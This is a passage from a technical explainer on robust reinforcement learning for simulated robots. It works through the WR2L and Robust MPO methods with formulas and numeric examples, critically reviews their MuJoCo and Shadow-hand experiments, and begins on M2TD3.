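$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\kappa}\,\|x-y\|^2.$$

Here $\kappa$ is a transport plan, which specifies how much sand moves from each point $x$ to each point $y$. The minimum is taken over all plans that turn $\mu$ into $\nu$. In the example, half the sand moves a squared distance of 4, so $W_2^2=2$.

WR2L uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the distributions of the next state in two simulators, given the same current state and action. If both simulators are deterministic, each distribution contains a single state, and the Wasserstein distance is the ordinary distance between the two states. For example, if the same push takes a hopper's torso to a height of 1.25 metres in one simulator and 1.23 in the other, and nothing else differs, the squared distance is 0.0004. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure,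 compares the probabilities of identical outcomes, so it would be infinite here because the two simulators never produce the same state. It would also be infinite if the second torso had landed five metres away, so it could not distinguish a slight change in the simulator from an absurd one.

The Wasserstein distance depends on the units used to measure the state. Unless the trainer rescales the state variables, a difference of 0.1 metres in position counts the same as a difference of 0.1 metres per second in velocity, although one may matter far more to the task.

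### A worst case within an average distance

Abdullah and colleagues write $\phi$ for the simulator parameters ($p$ in the earlier formulas) and $\phi_0$ for their reference values. With the policy represented by its network weights $\theta$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\min_\phi\;J(\theta,\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\,W_2^2\big(P_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_{\phi_0}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

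where $P_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state. This $\varepsilon$ is a limit on squared distance and has nothing to do with EPOpt's worst fraction.

A stricter alternative would apply the limit to every state and action separately, but a robot's states and actions are continuous, so this would create infinitely many constraints. Averaging replaces them with a single constraint that a trainer can estimate from samples. But it also lets the worst simulator differ greatly from the reference in rare situations. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a parameter that matters in only one per cent of the sampled situations may shift the next state there by a squared distance of 1.

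Abdullah and colleagues take the average over states and actions from a policy that acts uniformly at random. The limit therefore doesn't depend on the policy being trained and stays the same throughout training. But a legged robot with random torques at its joints soon falls over, so the sample may contain few of the states that a trained policy visits while running. The simulator could differ considerably from the reference in those states even if it barely differs in the sampled ones.

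The adversary fixes one $\phi$ for the whole episode, and all the transitions share it, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. WR2L therefore can't use the robust Bellman equation and must find the minimum another way.

### The worst parameters in closed form

Let $w(\phi)$ be the average squared distance in the constraint. Computing it exactly for every candidate $\phi$ would take too many simulator runs, so WR2L approximates it near $\phi_0$ with a Taylor expansion:

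$$w(\phi)\approx w(\phi_0)+\nabla w(\phi_0)^{\top}(\phi-\phi_0)+\tfrac12(\phi-\phi_0)^{\top}H_0\,(\phi-\phi_0).$$

The first term is zero because the reference simulator is at distance zero from itself. A squared distance can't be negative, so $\phi_0$ is a minimum of $w$ and the gradient there is zero too. Only the last term remains, and the constraint becomes

$$\tfrac12(\phi-\phi_0)^{\top}H_0\,(\phi-\phi_0)\le\varepsilon.$$

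$H_0$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $w$ at $\phi_0$. It measures how strongly the next states respond to each parameter and to each pair of parameters together. The permitted values of $\phi$ form an ellipsoid around $\phi_0$, long in directions that hardly change the motion and short in directions that change it a lot. The trainer therefore chooses one number, $\varepsilon$, instead of a range for every parameter.

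WR2L then approximates the return by a straight line. If $g$ is the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\phi$ at the current parameters, the search has to make $g^{\top}\phi$ as small as possible inside the ellipsoid. A linear function reaches its minimum on the boundary, at the point where

$$g+\lambda H_0(\phi-\phi_0)=0$$

for some positive number $\lambda$. Solving for $\phi$ gives $\phi-\phi_0=-\tfrac1\lambda H_0^{-1}g$. Putting this into the constraint, with equality because the point lies on the boundary, fixes $\lambda$:

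$$\phi=\phi_0-\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{g^{\top}H_0^{-1}g}}\;H_0^{-1}g.$$

With one parameter, the formula is easy to check by hand. If $\phi_0=1$, $H_0=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the constraint is $(\phi-1)^2\le0.01$, so $\phi$ may lie between 0.9 and 1.1. If the gradient $g$ is positive, the return rises with $\phi$, so the worst permitted value is 0.9. With $g=5$, the square root in the formula is 0.04 and $H_0^{-1}g$ is 2.5. Their product is 0.1, which again gives $\phi=0.9$. With $g=50$ the answer is the same, because the size of the gradient cancels and only its sign matters.

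With two parameters, the search must divide a limited distance budget between them. Suppose the distance has a second derivative of 2 with respect to the first parameter and 200 with respect to the second, with no interaction, so that changing the second alters the motion much more. If the return is equally sensitive to both, the formula lowers the first by about 0.1 and the second by about 0.001, and 99 per cent of the budget goes to the first. If the return is ten times as sensitive to the second, the reductions are 0.071 and 0.0071, and each uses half the budget. The search gives more of the budget to parameters that greatly reduce the agent's return for a small change in the motion.

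The formula has two problems. First, a parameter with no effect on the sampled transitions has a second derivative of zero, so $H_0$ has no inverse and the approximation puts no limit on that parameter. Second, the straight-line approximation of $J$ is reliable only near the current $\phi$. For example, a policy trained at $\phi_0=1$ may earn 100 there, 80 at 0.9 and 60 at 1.1. If the estimated slope at the start is slightly positive, the search moves to 0.9 and stays there, because every small move allowed from there raises the return. EPOpt's random draws would have included settings on both sides of 1.

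### Gradients from simulator runs alone

To compute $g$ directly, one would have to differentiate through the simulator's equations, including the moments when a foot hits the ground. WR2L treats the simulator as a black box and uses a zero-order method, which estimates derivatives from function values only. It adds random noise $\xi$, drawn from a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, to the parameters and records the resulting returns:

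$$g\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,[\,\xi\,J(\theta,\phi+\xi)\,].$$

The formula works because it gives more weight to noise that raises the return than to noise that lowers it. For example, if $\sigma=0.1$ and perturbing a single parameter by $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ gives returns of 520 and 480, the products $\xi J$ are 52 and $-48$. Their average is 2, and dividing by $\sigma^2=0.01$ gives 200, which is the slope of the line through the two points.

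Either run alone would have given a useless estimate, 5,200 from the first and $-4{,}800$ from the second, because the overall level of the return is much larger than the difference between the runs. A reliable gradient therefore needs either many episodes or perturbations in opposite pairs, and none of these episodes trains the policy.

A similar formula gives the Hessian:

$$H_0\approx\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\,w(\phi_0+\xi)\left(\frac{\xi\xi^{\top}}{\sigma^4}-\frac{I}{\sigma^2}\right)\right],$$

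where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the one-parameter example, $w(\phi_0+\xi)=\xi^2$. For bell-curve noise the average of $\xi^4$ is $3\sigma^4$ and the average of $\xi^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so the formula gives $3-1=2$, the correct value.

The two estimates need different access to the simulator. For the gradient, the trainer only has to set the parameters at the start of an episode and record the return, as in EPOpt. For the Hessian, the trainer has to branch from a state, comparing the next states that follow the same state and action under $\phi_0$ and $\phi_0+\xi$. The trainer can do this once, before training, because $H_0$ depends only on the reference simulator and the random policy. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) credits the method's use of sample averages for its ability to handle high-dimensional problems.

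### Alternating between simulator and policy

Training repeats two phases.

1. Hold the policy fixed. Estimate $g$ from perturbed simulator runs, use the closed-form solution to update $\phi$, and repeat until $\phi$ has almost stopped changing.
2. Hold $\phi$ fixed. Train the policy in that simulator with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, then return to the first phase.

The ellipsoid stays centred on $\phi_0$ throughout, so repeated updates can't carry the simulator further and further from the reference.

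The policy trains in one simulator at a time. If the search settles on low friction, the policy may learn to handle it but get worse on high friction. The next search then moves to high friction, and the policy may lose what it learned about low friction. Small alternating steps tend to settle on a compromise when the return is concave in the policy and convex in the parameters, but this isn't guaranteed for neural-network policies on legged robots. EPOpt is less prone to this problem because each of its updates mixes several settings.

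### The MuJoCo experiments

Abdullah and colleagues tested WR2L on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many robot-learning researchers use. They compared it with two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and two robust ones, RARL and PR-MDP. In PR-MDP, an adversary occasionally replaces the agent's action with a harmful one.

Some tests changed only a few parameters. On a pole-balancing task, the pole's length ranged from 0.3 to 3. A pole ten times as long topples about three times more slowly, so a policy tuned to one length mistimes its corrections at another. Across the experiments, Abdullah and colleagues report significant gains over both the ordinary and the robust algorithms.

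Tests with few parameters are little evidence of whether the gradient search is necessary, since a trainer could cover two parameters with a grid of a hundred simulators. The experiments that varied 11 parameters for the hopper and 21 for the half-cheetah are a better test. At ten values per parameter, a grid would need $10^{11}$ simulators for the hopper and $10^{21}$ for the half-cheetah. The gradient has only 11 or 21 components, and the Hessian has 66 or 231 distinct entries.

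Abdullah and colleagues then measured returns on 1,000 test systems with altered parameters. On the hopper, WR2L's returns were around 3,000, compared with around 1,000 without it. On the half-cheetah, WR2L's returns were around 4,500.

The hopper result is a large improvement, but its cause is less clear. None of the four baselines varies mass, friction or similar parameters during training, and EPOpt was not among them. In the EPOpt experiments, plain domain randomization had nearly doubled the hopper's mean return. Much of WR2L's gain could likewise come simply from training in altered simulators, rather than from finding the worst one. Comparing WR2L with domain randomization on the same 11 parameters, using the same number of simulated episodes, would distinguish the two explanations.

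A thousand test systems also cover very little of a 21-dimensional space. They show how the policy performs in a typical altered simulator, but the objective is to maximize the lowest return in the whole permitted region. To check that lowest return, someone would have to run a new search for the worst parameters against the finished policy. Abdullah and colleagues ran every test in simulation and left hardware experiments to future work.

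### When the adversary was a neural network

Before turning to simulator parameters, Abdullah and colleagues represented the transition model in WR2L as a neural network, so $\phi$ was the network's weights. The adversary could change these weights to lower the agent's return, within the same kind of distance limit.

A network can represent almost any change in the dynamics, which addresses the main complaint against EPOpt, that someone has to list masses and friction coefficients in advance. A trainer could also fit the network to recorded data, without an adjustable simulator.

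It failed because the worst-case networks did not obey the laws of physics. In one example, the adversary changed the angle of a pole without changing its angular velocity. A real pole's angle changes only when the pole rotates. The network took both values as part of the state and output both for the next state, but no constraint kept them consistent.

The distance limit doesn't prevent this. Suppose a pole is upright and motionless, and the time step is 0.02 seconds. If the adversary moves the angle by 0.05 radians and leaves the angular velocity at zero, the squared distance from the correct next state is 0.0025, well inside a limit of 0.01. A sideways push that produced the same squared distance could change the angular velocity by about 0.05 radians per second, which would move the angle by only 0.001 radians within the step, a fiftieth as far as the physically impossible change.

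An adversary that minimizes return will therefore tend to choose physically impossible dynamics, because they reduce return more per unit of distance. Ordinary prediction errors may be harmless, but this optimization selects for harmful ones. A policy trained against them learns to handle poles that jump from one angle to another, and it may give up speed or accuracy to do so, without becoming any safer with a heavier pole or on a rougher floor.

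A smaller $\varepsilon$ would shrink the jumps, but they would still be physically impossible, and the realistic changes would shrink too. One could build the missing rule into the network, for example by having it predict only accelerations and computing velocities and angles from them. This would fix the fault with the pole, but the network could still predict accelerations that create energy from nothing or push a foot through the floor, so each further law would need its own constraint. Later work on learned models addresses this problem with other methods.

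Abdullah and colleagues instead required a simulator with adjustable dynamics. The adversary may change the pole's length, but the simulator still computes accelerations from forces, velocities from accelerations and angles from velocities. The angle and angular velocity therefore agree for any $\phi$ the search tries, which Abdullah and colleagues describe as "valid dynamics". This requirement thus came from a practical failure, since the max-min objective itself makes sense for any parametrized transition model.

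### What a simulator leaves open

Even when the simulator's equations are valid, the search can choose parameter values that make no physical sense, because the ellipsoid doesn't require mass to be positive. With a reference mass of 1, a second derivative of 0.01 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula allows a change of about 1.4 in either direction and may return a mass of $-0.4$. The trainer therefore still has to set limits on individual parameters, which requires some of the judgement that the single number $\varepsilon$ was meant to replace.

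Positive but extreme values can also disrupt the search. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) describes a later method that looks for the worst simulator with an evolutionary search or a grid instead of gradients. The method got poor worst-case scores on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose range of masses and frictions extended almost to zero. The paper conjectures that a robot with almost no mass or friction moves chaotically, which makes the search very noisy. The noise would probably affect a gradient estimate too, since the estimate depends on small differences between returns.

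As with EPOpt, the real robot may not match the simulator at any parameter setting. The neural-network adversary could in principle have represented a flexible joint that a rigid-jointed simulator lacks, along with many physically impossible behaviors. Searching only over simulator parameters excludes those impossible cases, but it also excludes any real ones that the simulator's designers left out.

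WR2L also needs a simulator whose parameters it can change. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) includes it among methods that seem effective but "require simulator access and control", and disturbs the agent's actions instead. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) keeps the Wasserstein limit but drops the simulator parameters. It uses a duality theorem to convert a worst-case change in the transition model into a disturbance of the current state, which the algorithm can calculate without using parameters such as mass or friction. Its experiments covered only Cart-Pole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. Because the method limits only distance, the disturbance could also shift the pole's angle and not its velocity, as the neural-network adversary did.

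## Robust MPO: taking the worst next state from several simulators

Robust MPO, which Mankowitz and colleagues published in 2020, keeps the agent in the nominal environment and bases each learning update on the lowest-valued next state from three perturbed simulators. WR2L instead searches for one damaging simulator and then trains the policy inside it.

### How ordinary MPO learns

Robust MPO modifies maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), an actor-critic algorithm. Actor-critic algorithms train two neural networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$. This is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. EPOpt needs the return of a whole episode to judge a simulator setting. With a critic, the trainer can estimate the value of a single next state without simulating the rest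 of the episode.

MPO stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory of up to a million entries and learns from random batches of them. For each stored transition, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,\hat Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

Here $\hat Q$ is a copy of the critic that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally, so that the target doesn't shift with every update. To improve the policy, MPO samples 15 actions in each state of the batch, weights each in proportion to $e^{Q/\eta}$, and trains the policy network to imitate the weighted sample. The temperature $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best actions, and the algorithm adjusts it to keep each change in the policy small.

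Robust MPO replaces the target and leaves the rest alone:

$$y_{\text{robust}}=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2,3}\hat Q(s'_i,a'_i),\qquad a'_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s'_i),$$

where $s'_i$ is the next state that simulator $i$ produces from the same $s$ and $a$.

### One update with numbers

In one of the test tasks, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The three simulators have poles of 0.5, 1.9 and 2.1 metres, and the nominal environment uses the shortest. The reward per step is at most 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so no value can exceed 100.

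Suppose the reward for the current step is 0.9 whether the cart gets a hard push or a gentle one, and the critic assigns the following values to the next states.

| Action | Value at 0.5 m | Value at 1.9 m | Value at 2.1 m | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard push | 80 | 74 | 70 | 80.1 | 70.2 |
| Gentle push | 76 | 75 | 74 | 76.1 | 74.2 |

The ordinary target for the hard push is $0.9+0.99\times80=80.1$, and the robust target is $0.9+0.99\times70=70.2$. If the critic's current estimate is 78, ordinary MPO raises it and Robust MPO lowers it.

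The change affects the policy through the action weights. With $\eta=4$ and critic estimates equal to these targets, ordinary MPO gives the hard push about 2.7 times the weight of the gentle one. Robust MPO instead gives the gentle push about 2.7 times the weight of the hard one, so the policy becomes more cautious even though the agent has never acted with a long pole.

### Branching at every step

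The three next states must follow from the same state and action, so the trainer must be able to run each simulator from a given state. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to Robust MPO, describes the procedure in detail. Whenever the agent acts in the nominal environment, the program also computes the next state in every perturbed simulator and stores all the outcomes in one record. With three settings, an episode of 1,000 actions takes about 3,000 simulator steps.

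Copying a state between simulators is simple when only the length of a pole differs, because an angle and an angular velocity describe either pole, but it is harder when the change affects contact. For example, fingers that grip a cube 5 centimetres wide would be 5 millimetres away from each side of a cube 4 centimetres wide. The second simulator would then start from a state that might never arise if the hand had held the smaller cube from the beginning.

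Branching also simulates only one step with a different pole. After fifty steps with a 2.1-metre pole, the cart could be in a state that no nominal episode reaches, and the critic would have to extrapolate there. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term "off-transition-kernel" learning for the general problem of evaluating a policy under the worst transition model with samples from another model. Robust MPO removes part of this problem because its next states come from the perturbed simulators, but the states it branches from still come from the nominal one.

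This matters in the follow-up, where agents must also keep a cost, such as excessive joint speed, below a limit. An agent could meet the limit in the nominal environment while the learner estimated a violation in one of the other models. The researchers explain that the agent receives only next-state samples from those models, not full trajectories.

### A different worst setting at every step

Robust MPO takes the minimum over the simulators separately for each recorded state and action. It therefore assumes rectangularity, which means that its imaginary adversary may switch simulators at every step. In the version of the cart task where the pole starts hanging down, the critic can combine a long pole's outcomes during the swing with a short pole's outcomes at the top. The agent can therefore end up guarding against a pole that changes length mid-swing.

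Random actions can push the estimate lower still. As written, the target uses one sampled next action per simulator and then takes the minimum, so the minimum can reflect an unlucky action instead of a hard setting. Suppose all three settings have an expected value of 70, but the sampled action makes each value either 65 or 75 with equal probability. The minimum is 75 only when all three draws are good, which happens one time in eight, so it averages 66.25. That is almost four points below the expected value, even though the settings don't differ. Averaging over several next actions per simulator before taking the minimum would shrink this gap. EPOpt has a related problem when it ranks single episodes.

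### What the contraction result guarantees

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the robust Bellman operator turns a guess $V$ about the value of every state into a new guess:

$$(T^\pi V)(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\,V(s')\Big].$$

The operator is a contraction, which means that for any two guesses $U$ and $V$,

$$\max_s|T^\pi U(s)-T^\pi V(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s|U(s)-V(s)|.$$

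The minimum preserves this property even though $U$ and $V$ may have different worst settings. Suppose $T^\pi U(s)$ is larger than $T^\pi V(s)$. The proof evaluates both guesses in the setting that is worst for $V$, which can only raise the result for $U$ and leaves the result for $V$ unchanged. The gap in that setting is therefore at least as large as the gap between $T^\pi U(s)$ and $T^\pi V(s)$. Within a single setting the rewards cancel, leaving $\gamma$ times an average of $U-V$, which can't exceed $\gamma$ times the largest difference between $U$ and $V$. If $T^\pi V(s)$ is larger, the same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped.

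This is why repeated sweeps converge. With $\gamma=0.99$, 459 sweeps reduce the initial error at least a hundredfold. Mankowitz and colleagues extended the proof to an objective that also penalizes the policy for moving away from its previous version, which encourages exploration. The penalty doesn't depend on $V$, so it cancels as the reward does. Their main experiments use this objective. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes the contraction as the key reason theorists can analyse value-based robust learning with the same tools as other contractive algorithms.

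The guarantee applies to a table with an exact entry for every state. A neural network only approximates the operator's output, and the paper's own error bound shows how much this can matter. If the largest approximation error in any state is $\epsilon$, the bound on the final loss in value contains the term

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is $19{,}800\,\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. An error of 0.01 gives a bound of 198 in a task whose values lie between 0 and 100, so the bound rules nothing out. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the network would need to be accurate to about 0.0005 in every state, including states that the agent has never visited. Actual losses may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show it.

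Fitting the approximation can also stop the operator from being a contraction. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (2013) proved that the operator remains a contraction when the critic is a linear function of chosen features, but only under an added assumption and with a different measure of distance. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) points out that the fitting step may not be a contraction when distance is measured by the largest error, and its own convergence result requires assumptions about the discount factor. A neural critic is not linear in this sense. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) covers more general critics if the problem has a suitable low-complexity structure and the chosen functions can represent what the method has to learn. Nobody has shown that the networks in Robust MPO meet such conditions,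 so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

### Averaging the next states

Mankowitz and colleagues also tested a less pessimistic variant, called soft-robust, which replaces the minimum in the target with the average over the three simulators. In the pole example, the soft-robust target is 74.8 for the hard push and about 75.2 for the gentle one, so training with this variant slightly favors the gentle push.

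The corresponding operator is also a contraction. It is the ordinary Bellman operator for an averaged transition model

$$\bar p(s'\mid s,a)=\tfrac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i(s'\mid s,a),$$

which describes a world that picks one of the three poles at random before every step. Domain randomization also averages, but it keeps the same pole for a whole episode and lets the agent act with it.

### Nine control tasks

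The main experiments use nine MuJoCo tasks from the public DeepMind Control Suite. Mankowitz and colleagues varied one parameter in each task, with three values for training and three unseen values for testing. They trained each agent for 30,000 episodes and repeated every experiment five times. The nominal environment always had the training value furthest from the larger perturbations, usually the smallest value. The table gives lengths in metres and mass in kilograms.

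| Task | Parameter | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up | First pole length | 1.0, 1.025, 1.05 | 1.15, 1.2, 1.25 |
| Cart-pole balance | Pole length | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | Pole length | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Cheetah run | Torso length | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
| Hopper hop | Calf length | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 |
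| Hopper stand | Calf length | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.475, 0.5 |
| Pendulum swing-up | Ball mass | 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Walker run and walker walk | Thigh length | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |

The robust agent outperformed the ordinary one on all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary agent on eight but did not outperform the robust agent. In the walking task, the robust policy dragged one leg, while the ordinary policy had a regular gait.

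Some of the "unseen" test settings are much further from the training settings than others. A 2.0-metre pole lies between two training values, as do two of the three test lengths in cart-pole swing-up. But the walker's longest test thigh is 60 per cent longer than its longest training thigh, so the gain there shows extrapolation. Every task varies the same parameter in testing as in training, so the results are not evidence against Pinto and colleagues' objection that trainers cannot list every parameter that may differ.

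The soft-robust agent failed only on the cheetah, possibly because it trained on longer torsos than it was tested on. The nominal torso is 0.4 metres long, the other training torsos are longer, and all the test torsos are shorter. Averaging over the training set therefore shifts the agent's model of the task away from the test conditions. The robust agent still did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because a policy that can handle the hardest of several torsos generally has a wider margin for error.

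In a further test, Mankowitz and colleagues gradually increased the perturbation from its nominal value on two tasks, cart-pole balance and pendulum swing-up. The robust and soft-robust agents were both competitive with the ordinary agent in the nominal environment. The soft-robust agent did best at first, but its performance fell as the perturbations grew, and the robust agent held up better. The researchers also added the worst-case target to a second actor-critic algorithm, stochastic value gradients, and again found a significant improvement over the ordinary version on both tasks.

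The 2020 paper presents these results as bar charts. The follow-up gives numerical averages for six tasks with a maximum return of 1,000. Its agents train on three perturbations and are tested on nine or ten unseen ones. The follow-up adds the worst-case target to D4PG, another actor-critic algorithm, and to DMPO, a version of MPO whose critic predicts the whole distribution of returns. When applying the cost limit, the robust versions use the highest estimated cost among the simulators. "Excess cost" is how far the average cost exceeded the limit.

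| Agent | D4PG return | D4PG excess cost | DMPO return | DMPO excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Robust return | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Robust cost | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Robust return and cost | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making only the return target robust raised the return by 5 per cent with D4PG and 15 per cent with DMPO. These gains are moderate, and the reported standard deviations of 65 to 93 points are about as large as the differences or larger. The excess cost hardly changed, so applying the worst case to one quantity doesn't automatically make an agent safer in other respects. On a walker with altered thighs, the cost-robust agents stayed far below the cost limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues take as a sign that the method can be overly conservative.

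### The Shadow hand

Mankowitz and colleagues tested Robust MPO on a larger problem, in which a simulated Shadow hand, a type of robotic hand, must rotate a cube to a given orientation. The state has 79 dimensions, including joint positions, joint velocities and the cube's orientation. The action has 20 dimensions, one for the desired speed of each motor. An episode lasts 200 steps, or about ten seconds, and each of the five training runs had 6,000 episodes.

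The nominal cube was 5 centimetres wide, and the other two training cubes were 4.4 and 4 centimetres. The test cubes were 4.2, 3.6 and 3 centimetres. The robust agent outperformed the ordinary one, especially with the smaller cubes, and could manipulate cubes much smaller than the nominal one.

The experiment shows that the worst-case target still works when states and actions have many dimensions. Only the size of the cube varied, so the experiment doesn't test many uncertain parameters. Three values for each of the 11 hopper parameters in the WR2L experiments would require $3^{11}=177{,}147$ next states for every action, so a trainer would have to pick a few combinations and could easily miss the worst one. Mankowitz and colleagues found similar results with sets larger than three, but kept three to save computation.

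### More data and more settings

The robust learner receives three next states for every action, so its advantage might come from more data. To test this, Mankowitz and colleagues trained the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes on cart-pole balance and pendulum swing-up. Its performance on the test settings did not improve and in some cases fell, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal environment. The amount of data therefore doesn't explain the gain, though all the extra episodes had the same pole length or ball mass.

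The researchers also tested domain randomization on the same two tasks, adding variety by training an ordinary agent in all three simulators and averaging its learning errors. Robust MPO did significantly better with the same three settings. On the pendulum, training with 100 settings improved domain randomization's performance, but it still did not overtake Robust MPO with three.

The WR2L experiments did not include this kind of comparison. This comparison is limited because it covers only three tasks, two with three settings and one with 100, and because the methods differ in two ways. Robust MPO takes a minimum instead of an average, and it learns from one-step branches off nominal episodes instead of whole episodes in each simulator.

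The soft-robust agent helps separate these differences because it learns from the same kind of branches as the robust agent but averages them. The robust agent's better results on the test settings are therefore evidence that taking the minimum helps. But Mankowitz and colleagues reported in their 2019 preprint that the soft-robust agent also significantly outperformed domain randomization with three settings, although both average.

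The published paper attributes the difference between domain randomization and the soft-robust agent to the update. Domain randomization computes an error for each simulator and averages the errors, whereas the soft-robust agent averages the targets and computes one error. With a squared error, however, the two calculations give the same gradient whenever they start from the same state and action. In the pole example, the three targets for the hard push are 80.1, 74.2 and 70.2, and the current estimate is 78. The errors are about 2.1, −3.8 and −7.8, which average −3.2. The average target is 74.8, so its error is also −3.2.

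The difference must then come from something else, most plausibly the states in the training data. A domain-randomized agent spends two thirds of its time in the perturbed simulators and visits the states that arise there. This ought to help it with long poles, so its worse performance is surprising. The comparison shows that Robust MPO as a whole beat this form of domain randomization on two small tasks. Without an experiment that holds the visited states constant, it doesn't show how much of the margin came from the worst-case target.

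### Training values close to the test values

Mankowitz and colleagues then varied the training set. On the pendulum, they kept the first two ball masses at 1.0 and 1.1 kilograms and changed the third from 1.4 to 1.2, 1.3 or 2.0, while the test masses stayed at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. (The paper's text gives these values as arm lengths in metres.) Robust performance increased as the third value approached the test values. The test masses are all above the training range when the third mass is 1.2 or 1.3, and within it when the third mass is 2.0.

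The cart-pole balance experiments used test poles of 2.0 to 2.3 metres and tried 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 metres as the third value in the uncertainty set. The robust agents were nearly optimal when the third value was close to the test lengths. Performance dropped at 3.5 metres, where the agent was preparing for a pole much longer than any in the test. It still did significantly better than the ordinary agent, so on this task an exaggerated uncertainty set was better than none.

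Mankowitz and colleagues conclude that the robust agent can adapt to an unseen environment if the training set roughly captures that environment's dynamics. This condition is hard to meet when preparing a robot for a real task, because a trainer who picks 1.4 or 2.0 kilograms instead of 1.2 must already suspect that the real ball is heavier than the nominal one and have a rough idea of how much heavier.

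In the 2019 preprint, the pendulum's main training set used masses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and Mankowitz and colleagues found that replacing the third value with a larger one improved the test results. The published version uses 1.4 as the third value in the main experiment and keeps the same test masses. A trainer who has no access to the real task before deployment cannot revise the training set after seeing test results, as researchers can.

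The main experiments placed the nominal environment far from most of the test settings to highlight robustness to large perturbations. In another check, the researchers moved it to the middle or largest training value, and the ordinary agent improved wherever the move brought the nominal environment closer to the test settings. On cart-pole balance, the ordinary, robust and soft-robust agents then performed about equally well. On the pendulum, the robust agent kept a significant advantage with the middle value, which was still well below the test masses. The robust agent did at least as well as the ordinary one in every case.

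If a trainer knows that the real pole is about two metres long, ordinary training with a two-metre pole may be enough. Robust MPO is more useful when the trainer knows which parameter is uncertain and in which direction it is likely to differ, but not by how much. Mankowitz and colleagues note that practitioners commonly choose the set of simulators by hand and often know their domain well. For a replacement robotic arm, the manufacturer's tolerances could supply the range, but friction on an unfamiliar floor is harder to bound in advance.

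Even a trainer who knows the right range needs several simulators to represent it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) notes that creating multiple simulated environments is sometimes impossible, and instead trains in a single nominal environment with a computed uncertainty set. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried replacing the three simulators with transition models learned from recorded data, but the data had to come from systems that already differed in the relevant way.

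## M2TD3, IWOCS and a shared benchmark

Robust MPO compares a short, hand-picked list of simulators and may switch between them at every step, whereas M2TD3 searches a continuous range of parameter values and keeps each value fixed for a whole episode. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors. One controller has to work on all of them, and no arm changes during an episode. The trainer only has to set the parameters at the start of each episode, as in EPOpt.

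### A critic that takes the parameters as input

M2TD3 builds on TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic algorithm whose policy outputs one definite action in each state. The main change is to the critic, which receives the simulator parameters $p$ as a third input. $Q(s,a,p)$ estimates the return from action $a$ if the rest of the episode runs under $p$. Each stored transition includes the parameters that produced it, and the target for the critic is

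$$y=r+\gamma\,\hat Q(s',\pi(s'),p).$$

The same $p$ appears on both sides. A transition recorded with a heavy torso trains the estimate for a heavy torso, and the future return in the target assumes that the torso stays heavy. Robust MPO instead takes the minimum over simulators when it computes the future return in the target.

M2TD3 looks for the worst parameters when it updates the policy. For a batch of $M$ stored states, it computes

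$$J(\theta,\hat p)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}Q(s_i,\pi_\theta(s_i),\hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is a candidate for the worst setting. It then changes the policy weights $\theta$ to raise $J$ and changes $\hat p$ to lower it. WR2L has to run perturbed simulators to find out how the return responds to a parameter. M2TD3 differentiates the critic network instead, which requires no extra simulation.

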